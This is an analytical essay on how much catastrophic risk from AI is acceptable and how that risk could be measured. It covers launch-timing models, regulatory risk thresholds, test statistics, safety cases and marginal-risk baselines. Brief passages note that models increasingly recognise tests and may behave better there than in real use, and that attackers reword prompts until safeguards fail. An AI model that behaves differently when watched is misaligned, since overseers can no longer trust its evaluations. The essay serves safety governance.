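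The simplest approach compares life expectancy with and without launching superintelligent AI. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the AI developed medicine that held everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If the launch had probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy after launch would be (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If the medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33 per cent.

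Besides launching now or never, developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would lower the chance of catastrophe by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the extra year would, on average, lose about as many lives as it saved.

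In Bostrom's model, valuing distant years less than near ones usually delays the best launch date, while expecting life to be much better after launch brings it forward. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many versions of the model, the best plan is therefore to finish the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

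Bostrom's argument depends mostly on the 1,400 years of life and on the assumption that only superintelligence can provide them. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI could slow ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence, as Bostrom accepts. For the same reason, a developer cannot count the 1,400 years as a benefit of its next chatbot. Unless that release brings life-extending medicine closer, delaying it by six months does not deprive anyone of centuries of life.

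Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom had said openly that he was leaving future people out. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would defend this only as a possible component of a more complex view, not as the correct stance all things considered. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that nobody can take an acceptable risk of extinction directly from the model.

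### Growth against extinction

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's analysis is longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with higher consumption instead and finds much lower limits on acceptable risk. It supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year and that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption at a 1 per cent risk of extinction, so it is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than ten times yearly consumption. That ratio rises as people get richer, and society should stop using AI when it reaches ten.

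How soon the ratio reaches ten, the point at which society should stop, depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare (log utility), this takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. Economists often assume instead that welfare approaches a ceiling as people get richer. In that case society should stop after about two to five years, with a total extinction risk of 2 to 4 per cent.

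The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2 per cent, society should stop when the value-of-life ratio reaches five rather than ten. The ratio is already above five, so society should not start at all. Jones calls both rates "completely made up".

A second model calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking, so it doesn't require an estimate of the actual risk. It also allows for the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

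| How fast extra consumption loses value | Largest risk worth taking for 10% growth | Largest risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life raises the limits on acceptable risk so much because the gain and the potential loss are both measured in years of life. An extra decade of healthy life adds much more to a person's welfare than a tenth car does. This also explains most of the difference between Jones's limits and Bostrom's, since Bostrom assumes that medicine multiplies remaining life by 35.

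Even someone who accepts the gamble should pay to make it safer. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head in the United States. Jones then allows for the possibility that safety spending works poorly. Across 10 million simulations that counted only people now alive, the best level of spending averaged about 8 per cent of national income a year. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. If the Hand formula is applied to a whole country, omitting the precautions would be negligent on most of these assumptions.

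### Who gains and who loses

An expected value doesn't show who bears the loss. Bostrom's simplest calculation would also justify a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each, since the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost nobody would accept the comparison with surgery in that case. Jones notes the same feature in his own model, where the certain death of a tenth of the population is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

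Even if everyone faces the same danger, some people stand to gain more than others. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, his formula implies that a person with eight years left should favour a launch once the risk is down to about 54 per cent, while a child with 70 years left should wait until it is about 11 per cent. Whoever chooses between these preferences may have unusual interests. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger ones.

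Economists commonly reply that if the total gain is large enough, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. A developer could actually do this for some harms, for instance by paying into a fund for victims of AI fraud, but it cannot compensate people who die. A better defence considers many decisions together. A society that always picks the option with the largest total gain may leave nearly everyone better off over a lifetime. For example, the pensioner who loses money to a fraudster's letter may live longer because of a drug that AI helped to discover. This defence works only if the losses do not keep falling on the same people. Giving extra weight to losses suffered by the worst off would help, though some philosophers hold that certain impositions violate a person's rights however large the total gain.

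### Small chances of enormous losses

Expected-value reasoning about extinction can let a tiny probability outweigh everything else, much as Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice involved in believing in God. Häggström notes that if one counts all the people who might live after humanity had settled other galaxies, an extinction probability of 10^-30 can still produce trillions of expected deaths. Refusing to accept any risk of that size would rule out even everyday actions such as crossing a road.

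Enormous gains can also outweigh everything else in the calculation. In Jones's model, if AI could bring infinite consumption and the value of extra consumption fell no faster than under log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. Putting a ceiling on welfare lowers the highest acceptable extinction risk to between 2 and 7 per cent, provided that AI does not also lengthen lives.

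A rule of ignoring probabilities below some cut-off would let a developer split a serious risk into many small ones, each below the cut-off, and ignore them all. The better reply is that the probabilities in dispute are mostly not tiny. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Such estimates may be badly wrong, but a person who takes them seriously is not making Pascal's argument. A 5 per cent chance of losing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

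### Effects with no agreed value

Analysts have a conventional way to assign a monetary value to deaths, but not to many of the effects of a general-purpose AI system. A chatbot may comfort a widower and also give him less reason to call his daughter. Pupils may get better explanations of algebra but less practice at writing. People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether these changes are good, but an analyst who leaves them out is in effect valuing them at zero.

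When a benefit or harm has not been priced, analysts usually work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. If a system's priced benefits exceed its priced harms by $1 billion a year and it has 100 million users, the unpriced harms would have to average more than $10 per user per year to outweigh that surplus. Some people would find harms of that size plausible for a companion chatbot for teenagers but not for a spreadsheet assistant. The method works well when the margin is wide, and when the margin is narrow it at least helps people identify what they disagree about.

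Cost-benefit analysis handles diffuse harm better than the law on defective products does, because an analyst can add up small effects across millions of uses without tracing any one of them to a defect. If a system makes each of 100 million people slightly worse at checking what they read, the analysis should count the total harm even though no single user could sue over it. But someone must first notice the effect and separate it from everything else that changed in the same years, and a developer deciding whether to release a model next month doesn't have the data to do that.

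## How low must the risk be, and can anyone show that it is?

A risk threshold spares companies most of the work of a cost-benefit analysis. The regulator weighs the benefits once, when it sets the limit, and companies then only have to stay below it. A developer that expects its next model to cure diseases gets no extra allowance. But the developer must still estimate its own risk and convince someone else that the estimate is right, which is much harder for AI than for aircraft.

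### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects risk limits from several dangerous industries. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

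Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe the American limits for nuclear power. Operators must show that damage to a reactor's core will happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. The limit on releases is stricter because core damage ruins the plant but may hurt nobody outside it if the containment building holds. Each limit applies to a single reactor, and the world has more than 400. If every reactor only just met the limit on core damage, core damage would happen somewhere about once every 25 years.

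In both industries, the regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, and the company has to prove its plant or aircraft is safe enough. Behrens and Özcan point out that such systems often came only after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dams failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976.

### As low as reasonably practicable

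Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits to judge the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until the next reduction would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a coal miner's death, in which the judges interpreted the words "reasonably practicable" in an older mining law. In 1974 Parliament extended the standard to workplaces generally.

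ALARP demands more than the Hand formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. For example, the Hand formula would not require a $60,000 safeguard that prevents injuries valued at $10,000. Under ALARP, the operator could leave it out only by arguing that six to one is a gross disproportion, and there is no agreed ratio at which a disproportion becomes gross. Koessler and colleagues note that critics object to this vagueness. Some critics also think the rule makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation.

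A simple limit gives a company no reason to reduce a risk that is already just below it. This is corrected by ALARP, which in effect requires the company to remove added harm even when the total risk is tolerable. If a chatbot developer could stop a rare kind of dangerous medical advice with an afternoon's work, it would have to do so.

### Larger accidents must be rarer

Regulators often set one limit for the risk to any individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. They can draw the second limit as a line on a graph, showing how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people. Suppose accidents that kill ten or more people may happen at most once in 1,000 years, and the permitted frequency falls to a tenth each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. Accidents that kill 1,000 or more may then happen at most once in 100,000 years. Some regulators draw a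 steeper line because they regard one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

Existing limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a comparison of limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly probability of 1 in a million is acceptable, while under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in a billion is unacceptable. The activities differ, but hardly by enough to explain a factor of a thousand.

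These curves were not meant for human extinction, but one can be extended to cover it. Under the British limits, a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for an accident that kills 1,000 people. If the limit fell tenfold with each tenfold increase in deaths, it would be 1 in 80 billion per year for an accident that killed all 8 billion people. Even a limit a million times looser would be only 1 in 80,000 per year. The cost-benefit models of Bostrom and Jones can justify risks of several per cent or much more, so a developer's choice of method matters far more here than any refinement of the estimates.

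There is also no settled way to choose the limit. Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators instead used aviation to estimate how much benefit, measured by company revenue, society requires for each death, and then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in the developer's revenue.

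### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues give a template for a limit on AI risk, under which the probability that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. They don't specify either quantity. They contrast this kind of limit with a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might require extra safeguards once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

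A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk threshold, because testers can give the model tasks and see whether it completes them. But risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society can defend itself. A developer that ignores these factors may restrict a harmless ability or permit a dangerous one.

Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to choose a risk threshold first and use it to set the capability threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the acceptable yearly probability of a successful AI-assisted biological attack is 1 in 10,000, and that one group makes a serious attempt every five years. The model must then raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than 1 in 2,000. The developer would look for laboratory tasks that a model could complete only if it gave more help than that, and success on those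 tasks would become the capability threshold. If attempts happened every six months instead, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller. Intelligence agencies know more than developers about how often such attempts happen, but less about the model.

Fixing the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. It also lets the company compare its spending on different dangers, since it can measure biological and cyber risks in the same units. But it gives the company a stronger incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different outside assessors to judge different steps of an attack, so that nobody can aim for a convenient total.

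Their main reservation is that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and treat risk thresholds as one consideration among several. A company could even keep a capability threshold it found too loose, if the capability was very beneficial or there was good reason to distrust the risk estimate. This is sensible advice if the company is honest, but a dishonest company could use these exceptions to disregard a risk threshold whenever it became inconvenient.

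Campos and colleagues propose a stricter approach, in which a developer, or preferably a regulator, sets a risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurable signals, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, may be developed further only under a specified level of security against theft. This pair is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. If the developer cannot achieve the required security, it must stop development.

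They also describe the tolerance as a budget. A company that wants a better programming model could accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from something else, within its permitted total. This makes the trade-off visible, but the link between a test score and a sum of money is the weakest part of the scheme. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still difficult to establish.

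In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend using numbers only where the evidence can support them. Cyberattacks are a good candidate because organisations already report incidents, and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. It is hard to put numbers on a loss of human control over AI because its severity could vary so widely. For such risks, they recommend describing a set of harmful scenarios and treating it as a warning if part of one occurs.

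### What experts want from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part in autumn 2024, from universities, governments, companies and civil society. They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They disagreed most strongly that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), and less strongly that governments alone should (−0.42).

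The experts rejected a single limit for unacceptable risk (−0.67), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical. Koessler and colleagues propose basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Participants from the private sector were close to neutral on this (−0.08), while the others agreed (0.70). The survey is weaker evidence that experts want thresholds at all, because it did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues accept that their questions may have implied that they were.

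### As safe as flying

Members of the public seem more willing to name a standard. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed in 2025 expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. He puts the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher and compares it to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

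Noetel does not show the calculation, but the comparison seems to be between yearly deaths, since 4,000 times 150 is 600,000, and five full airliners crashing every day would kill about that many people in a year. The deaths from flying are real, whereas those from AI are an expected value based on forecasts, which Noetel gives as a 2 to 12 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100. Over 75 years, 600,000 deaths a year would total 45 million, which is also roughly the expected number of deaths from a 2 per cent chance of killing about 2.2 billion people.

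The aviation figure is also open to question. Fortune (2025) cites research that found 1 death per 13.7 million passenger boardings worldwide from 2018 to 2022. Noetel's figures imply 4.5 billion boardings a year, so this higher rate would mean about 330 deaths a year and reduce the gap from a factor of 4,000 to about 1,800. That would still support his argument.

It is less clear what the 94 per cent were asking for, because "as safe as aviation" doesn't specify a unit of risk. If people have a billion conversations with AI systems every day, and each may carry the same risk of death as a flight, AI could cause about 12,000 deaths a year. If AI as a whole may cause no more deaths than aviation does, the limit would be 150 a year. A third reading is to compare each person's yearly risk of death. Noetel's 600,000 expected deaths, shared among 8 billion people, give a risk of about 1 in 13,000,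 which is just within the British limit for a nuclear plant. The same risk looks far worse on a curve that requires larger accidents to be rarer, because most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster.

Other questions in the survey specified the risk, so the answers are easier to interpret. Eighty per cent of respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Under Bostrom's simplest formula, a risk of up to 33 per cent would be acceptable for the 20 extra years alone.

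### Per model, per developer or per year

A strict limit on the risk from each release can still allow a very large total risk. Häggström warned against accepting a 2 per cent risk of extinction for every new model. If 35 releases each carry an independent 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent. Five companies releasing seven such models each would together create this risk, even though none had exceeded the limit. Keeping the total risk to 2 per cent would require limiting the risk from each release to about 0.06 per cent, or 1 in 1,700.

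The calculation assumes the risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose the 2 per cent mostly reflects doubt about whether a shared training method produces dangerous systems. If the method is safe, all 35 releases are safe, and the total risk may be little more than 2 per cent. But later models are usually more capable, so a safe first release is only limited evidence that the thirty-fifth will be safe.

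Every unit for setting a risk limit has a drawback. A limit per model lets a company that releases five updates a year take five times the risk of a company that releases one. A limit per developer lets total risk grow whenever a new company enters the market. A yearly limit for the whole industry is closest to what matters to the people exposed because, as Caputo and colleagues point out, society accepts the risk from all companies together. But somebody then has to divide the allowance among competitors, including foreign ones.

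Older industries have had to decide whether a risk limit applies to each hazard or to the total. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total almost unchanged. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft applies to each type of catastrophic failure. The people who set it assumed that a plane had about a hundred of these, which makes the total about 1 in 10 million flight-hours. An AI developer that divided misuse into a hundred categories and applied the same limit to each would allow a total risk a hundred times that limit.

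A risk limit also needs a period and an area over which harm is counted. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 12-month period would suit a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. American nuclear regulators assess individual risk for people within 1 mile of a plant and risk to the wider population within 50 miles. For an AI system that anyone can use over the internet, the area may have to be the whole world.

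Diffuse harm is the hardest to express in any of these units. A yearly limit on total harm could cover it in principle, because it counts all uses together. However, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could be confined to direct effects, such as injuries to users and attacks by criminals, and exclude job losses caused by AI. Their reason is practical, since a developer would otherwise have to answer for countless harms to which its system had contributed only slightly. But a system could then meet every limit while its combined effects on employment went uncounted. Caputo and colleagues add that damage to public information or fundamental rights may be impossible to quantify.

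### How many tests would be enough?

Once a regulator has chosen a limit and a unit, the simplest way to show that a system meets the limit is to test it many times and find no failures. If each independent trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. So 500 prescriptions without a serious error in the Utah acne pilot would have shown only that the rate of serious error was below about 0.6 per cent.

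| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in 30 million | 90 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A thousand planes flying day and night would take about 340 years to log 3 billion flight-hours. Manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often the failures would coincide. If three independent hydraulic systems each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a given hour, the chance of all three failing in that hour would be 1 in a billion. This calculation doesn't hold if one broken engine can cut all three systems' pipes, so designers keep the pipes apart. AI developers can't make a comparable calculation because a neural network does not consist of parts with known failure rates. If a developer uses one model to check another, both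 may make the same mistakes.

Test conversations are cheap to run. At one cent each, 3 million would cost $30,000. Checking the answers would cost more, because a person who spent one minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. An automated checker would be much faster, but if it caught only half of the failures, the developer would need twice as many clean trials.

A single failure in n tests raises the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer corrects the fault and repeats the same tests, a clean result shows mainly that this fault is gone. The developer needs new tests to learn about faults it has not found.

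For a yearly limit on catastrophe, each trial is a year, and there is only one world to observe. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without a catastrophe caused by AI. By the same statistical reasoning, this record rules out a constant yearly risk only if that risk is above about 53 per cent. The record is even weaker evidence about the future, because the next systems will be more capable than those of the past four years.

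### Why tests differ from real use

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Testers can sample ordinary requests from an existing chatbot's records, but people use a new model in new ways. Someone may talk to it for six weeks about a delusion, or connect it to a company's payment system. Testers would learn little about either case from a million short questions.

Deliberate misuse is harder to test for, because an attacker will keep rewording a request until a safeguard fails. Random testing would almost certainly miss a string of words that defeated the safeguard but appeared only once in a billion random requests. Once somebody finds that string and posts it online, it may work every time. The failure rate then depends on how hard people search and how quickly the developer responds, so no number of earlier trials can establish it.

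Models also increasingly notice when a situation is a test, so their good behaviour there may not continue in ordinary use.

Capability tests avoid some of these difficulties, since the tester wants to know what the model can do at its best. But they can underestimate the model, because a more skilful user or better tools might get it to succeed at a dangerous task it failed in testing. Caputo and colleagues therefore describe capability evaluations as giving lower bounds. A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold needs an upper bound, so it has to allow a margin for any capabilities its testers failed to draw out.

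### Safety cases

When testing alone cannot show that a risk is low enough, engineers may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A British nuclear operator's safety case lists the hazards of its plant and explains how the operator has controlled them and why reducing the risk further would cost too much. The regulator reviews the case, and the operator must keep it up to date.

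For an AI model, the top claim might be that it will not give a novice serious help with a cyberattack. The evidence might be that twenty novices with the model's assistance failed to break into a test network in a week. The argument linking the two must justify treating this result as a fair guide to what thousands of criminals could do in a year, and must address what happens if someone removes the model's safeguards. Setting out the argument does not make the claim true, but it lets a critic see which assumption to challenge.

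Feakins and colleagues think that much of the work on AI safety cases uses the name without enough of the method. One published template presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument linking the evidence to the claim. They also object that developers usually make the case after they have built the model, when the main question is whether tests have revealed a problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case for AI should therefore begin before training, with choices such as whether to remove dangerous biological material from the training data, and continue until the developer retires the model.

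Without that work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the related criticism that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and he thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does gather evidence, throughout development. This is a persuasive description of good practice, but a company racing to release a model has a strong incentive to write a safety case that only justifies the release.

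General-purpose AI also fits the definition of a safety case poorly. A traditional safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A developer can write one for a hospital's appointment assistant, but for a model with no fixed use, the developer has to limit the claim to a few specified dangers, such as biological weapons, and leave the rest of the model's uses without a case.

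### Expert forecasts

Forecasts can cover events that nobody can test, so it is tempting to use them where a safety case lacks evidence. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the judgments of 272 experts, gathered by the Delphi method, in which participants typically give estimates, see how the group answered and then revise their own. University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were each more than 10 per cent likely to cause catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

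These numbers are difficult to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. The risks surely overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but experts who judge each risk separately may not notice how high a total their answers imply. The threshold for financial loss is also much easier to reach than the one for deaths, so the figures are not forecasts of mass death.

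Forecasters build their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and they have no comparable record on unprecedented disasters. Nobody can check whether an estimate of 1 in a million for such an event is right even to within a factor of a hundred. Forecasts are therefore more useful for showing that a system exceeds a strict limit than for showing that it meets one. If one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and another at 12 per cent, both estimates far exceed a limit of 1 in a million, but under a limit of 5 per cent the choice of forecaster would decide whether the developer could go ahead.

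## Compared with what should the risk be judged?

A company may be unable to show that a new system meets an absolute limit such as 1 in a million, but it can often show that the system is no more dangerous than what people use now. European transport regulators apply a rule based on this comparison, known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". Ziosi and colleagues explain that under this rule a new system must not bring more risk than the existing state of the art. The comparison covers the whole system, so a new train could have slightly worse doors if its brakes were enough better to compensate.

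Comparing two systems is often easier than measuring either one, because many sources of error affect both alike. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI but can't establish how often either gives the right answer, perhaps because outcomes take years to appear. Many existing processes are considered safe only by convention, so matching one doesn't show that the AI system's risk is acceptable. GAMAB has the same weakness, since it accepts whatever risk the old system imposed.

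### Positive risk balance

In 2017 a German government ethics commission held that licensing automated cars was justifiable only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Koopman and the law professor Widen accept this condition as necessary but not sufficient.

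Koopman and Widen first object that the human baseline is hard to construct. A new robotaxi on quiet city streets in good weather has an unfair advantage over the average American driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow or after drinking. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies about fivefold with the type of road alone. Deaths are also too rare to allow a quick comparison. Americans suffer about one road death per 74 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need to drive some 220 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each.

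A favourable balance can also mask a component that adds risk. Suppose a manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking to a car, which makes it much safer, and then adds a computer driver, which makes it somewhat more dangerous. The finished car may still be safer than the average car on the road, but its owner would be safer driving it by hand. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

Their most important objection concerns who gets hurt. In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone they kill is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He thinks the public would rightly reject this. He would therefore treat a positive risk balance as one of several requirements, along with obeying traffic laws and not substantially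 raising the risk to any identifiable group.

A critic could reply that keeping these cars off the road would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. In Koopman's example, the obvious answer is to make the cars stop at red lights, because running them adds harm. The choice is harder when nobody can remove the new danger. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. There are 900 fewer deaths overall, but pedestrians bear a new risk so that occupants can travel more safely.

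A chatbot could give better medical advice than a web search on average but be much worse for people with delusions. A general-purpose system also has no single predecessor. It may replace a doctor for one patient, a search engine for another, and nothing for someone who would otherwise have ignored the symptom.

### Marginal risk and open models

GAMAB allows no increase in total risk. Many AI developers use a more permissive comparison, marginal risk, which they can define as follows:

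marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline

The risk with a release and the risk without it must refer to the same harm, population and period. If the yearly probability of a certain kind of attack is 20 in 10,000 without a release and 22 in 10,000 with it, the marginal risk is 2 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the difference in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

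The idea became prominent in AI through a dispute about open weights. Critics had warned that freely downloadable models would help criminals and terrorists. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much more these models helped than closed models or a web search already did. A model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

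Their framework has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the current defences against it. Next the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to this risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

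They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones to find and repair the same flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people without skill produce them, and many of the models could run on a phone or laptop. Developers of closed models could at least block such requests.

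These judgments date from February 2024, and the low one for security flaws is no longer reliable. It depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's model Astra had neared the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Astra is a closed model, so this doesn't measure the marginal risk of open ones, but it does show how far cyber capabilities have advanced.

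The evidence on biology is also dated. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies which found that language models gave would-be attackers no significant advantage over using the internet. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. Even a good comparison at release can miss later harm, because others may fine-tune an open model and weaken its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness and can't assess a danger that nobody has thought of.

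### The choice of baseline

A developer's choice of baseline can change the result more than any property of the model. Suppose a new model would bring the yearly probability of an attack to 22 in 10,000. Each baseline in this invented example includes everything in the rows above it.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline (per 10,000) | Marginal risk of the new model (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 12 |
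| Existing tools, such as search engines and specialised software | 13 | 9 |
| The developer's last model | 17 | 5 |
| Rivals' best models | 21 | 1 |

A developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of 12 or of 1, depending on what it compares the model with. A comparison with rivals' models shows how much this release would change, which is useful to someone deciding whether to block it. The total danger AI has created matters more to the people exposed to it, and measuring that requires a comparison with a world without AI.

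Nobody can observe a world without language models any longer, so analysts have to estimate what the risk would be in one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes doing this from historical frequencies, incident reports and the advice of specialists. This approach suits fraud or cyberattacks, which criminals carried out long before chatbots, but not scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. That risk would not exist without AI, so the marginal risk over a no-AI baseline is the whole risk.

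Human performance is a different sort of baseline, because using it means comparing two ways of doing the same task. A developer might test whether a model drafts contracts with fewer serious errors than lawyers do. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such comparisons need to be more rigorous and transparent. The results also depend heavily on which humans take part. Koopman imagines a fleet of automated cars that all drive as well as an average 18-year-old. Society lets 18-year-olds drive partly because they are a small share of drivers and soon improve. If every car drove like one, the roads could become more dangerous even though each car met a human standard.

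### How small increases add up

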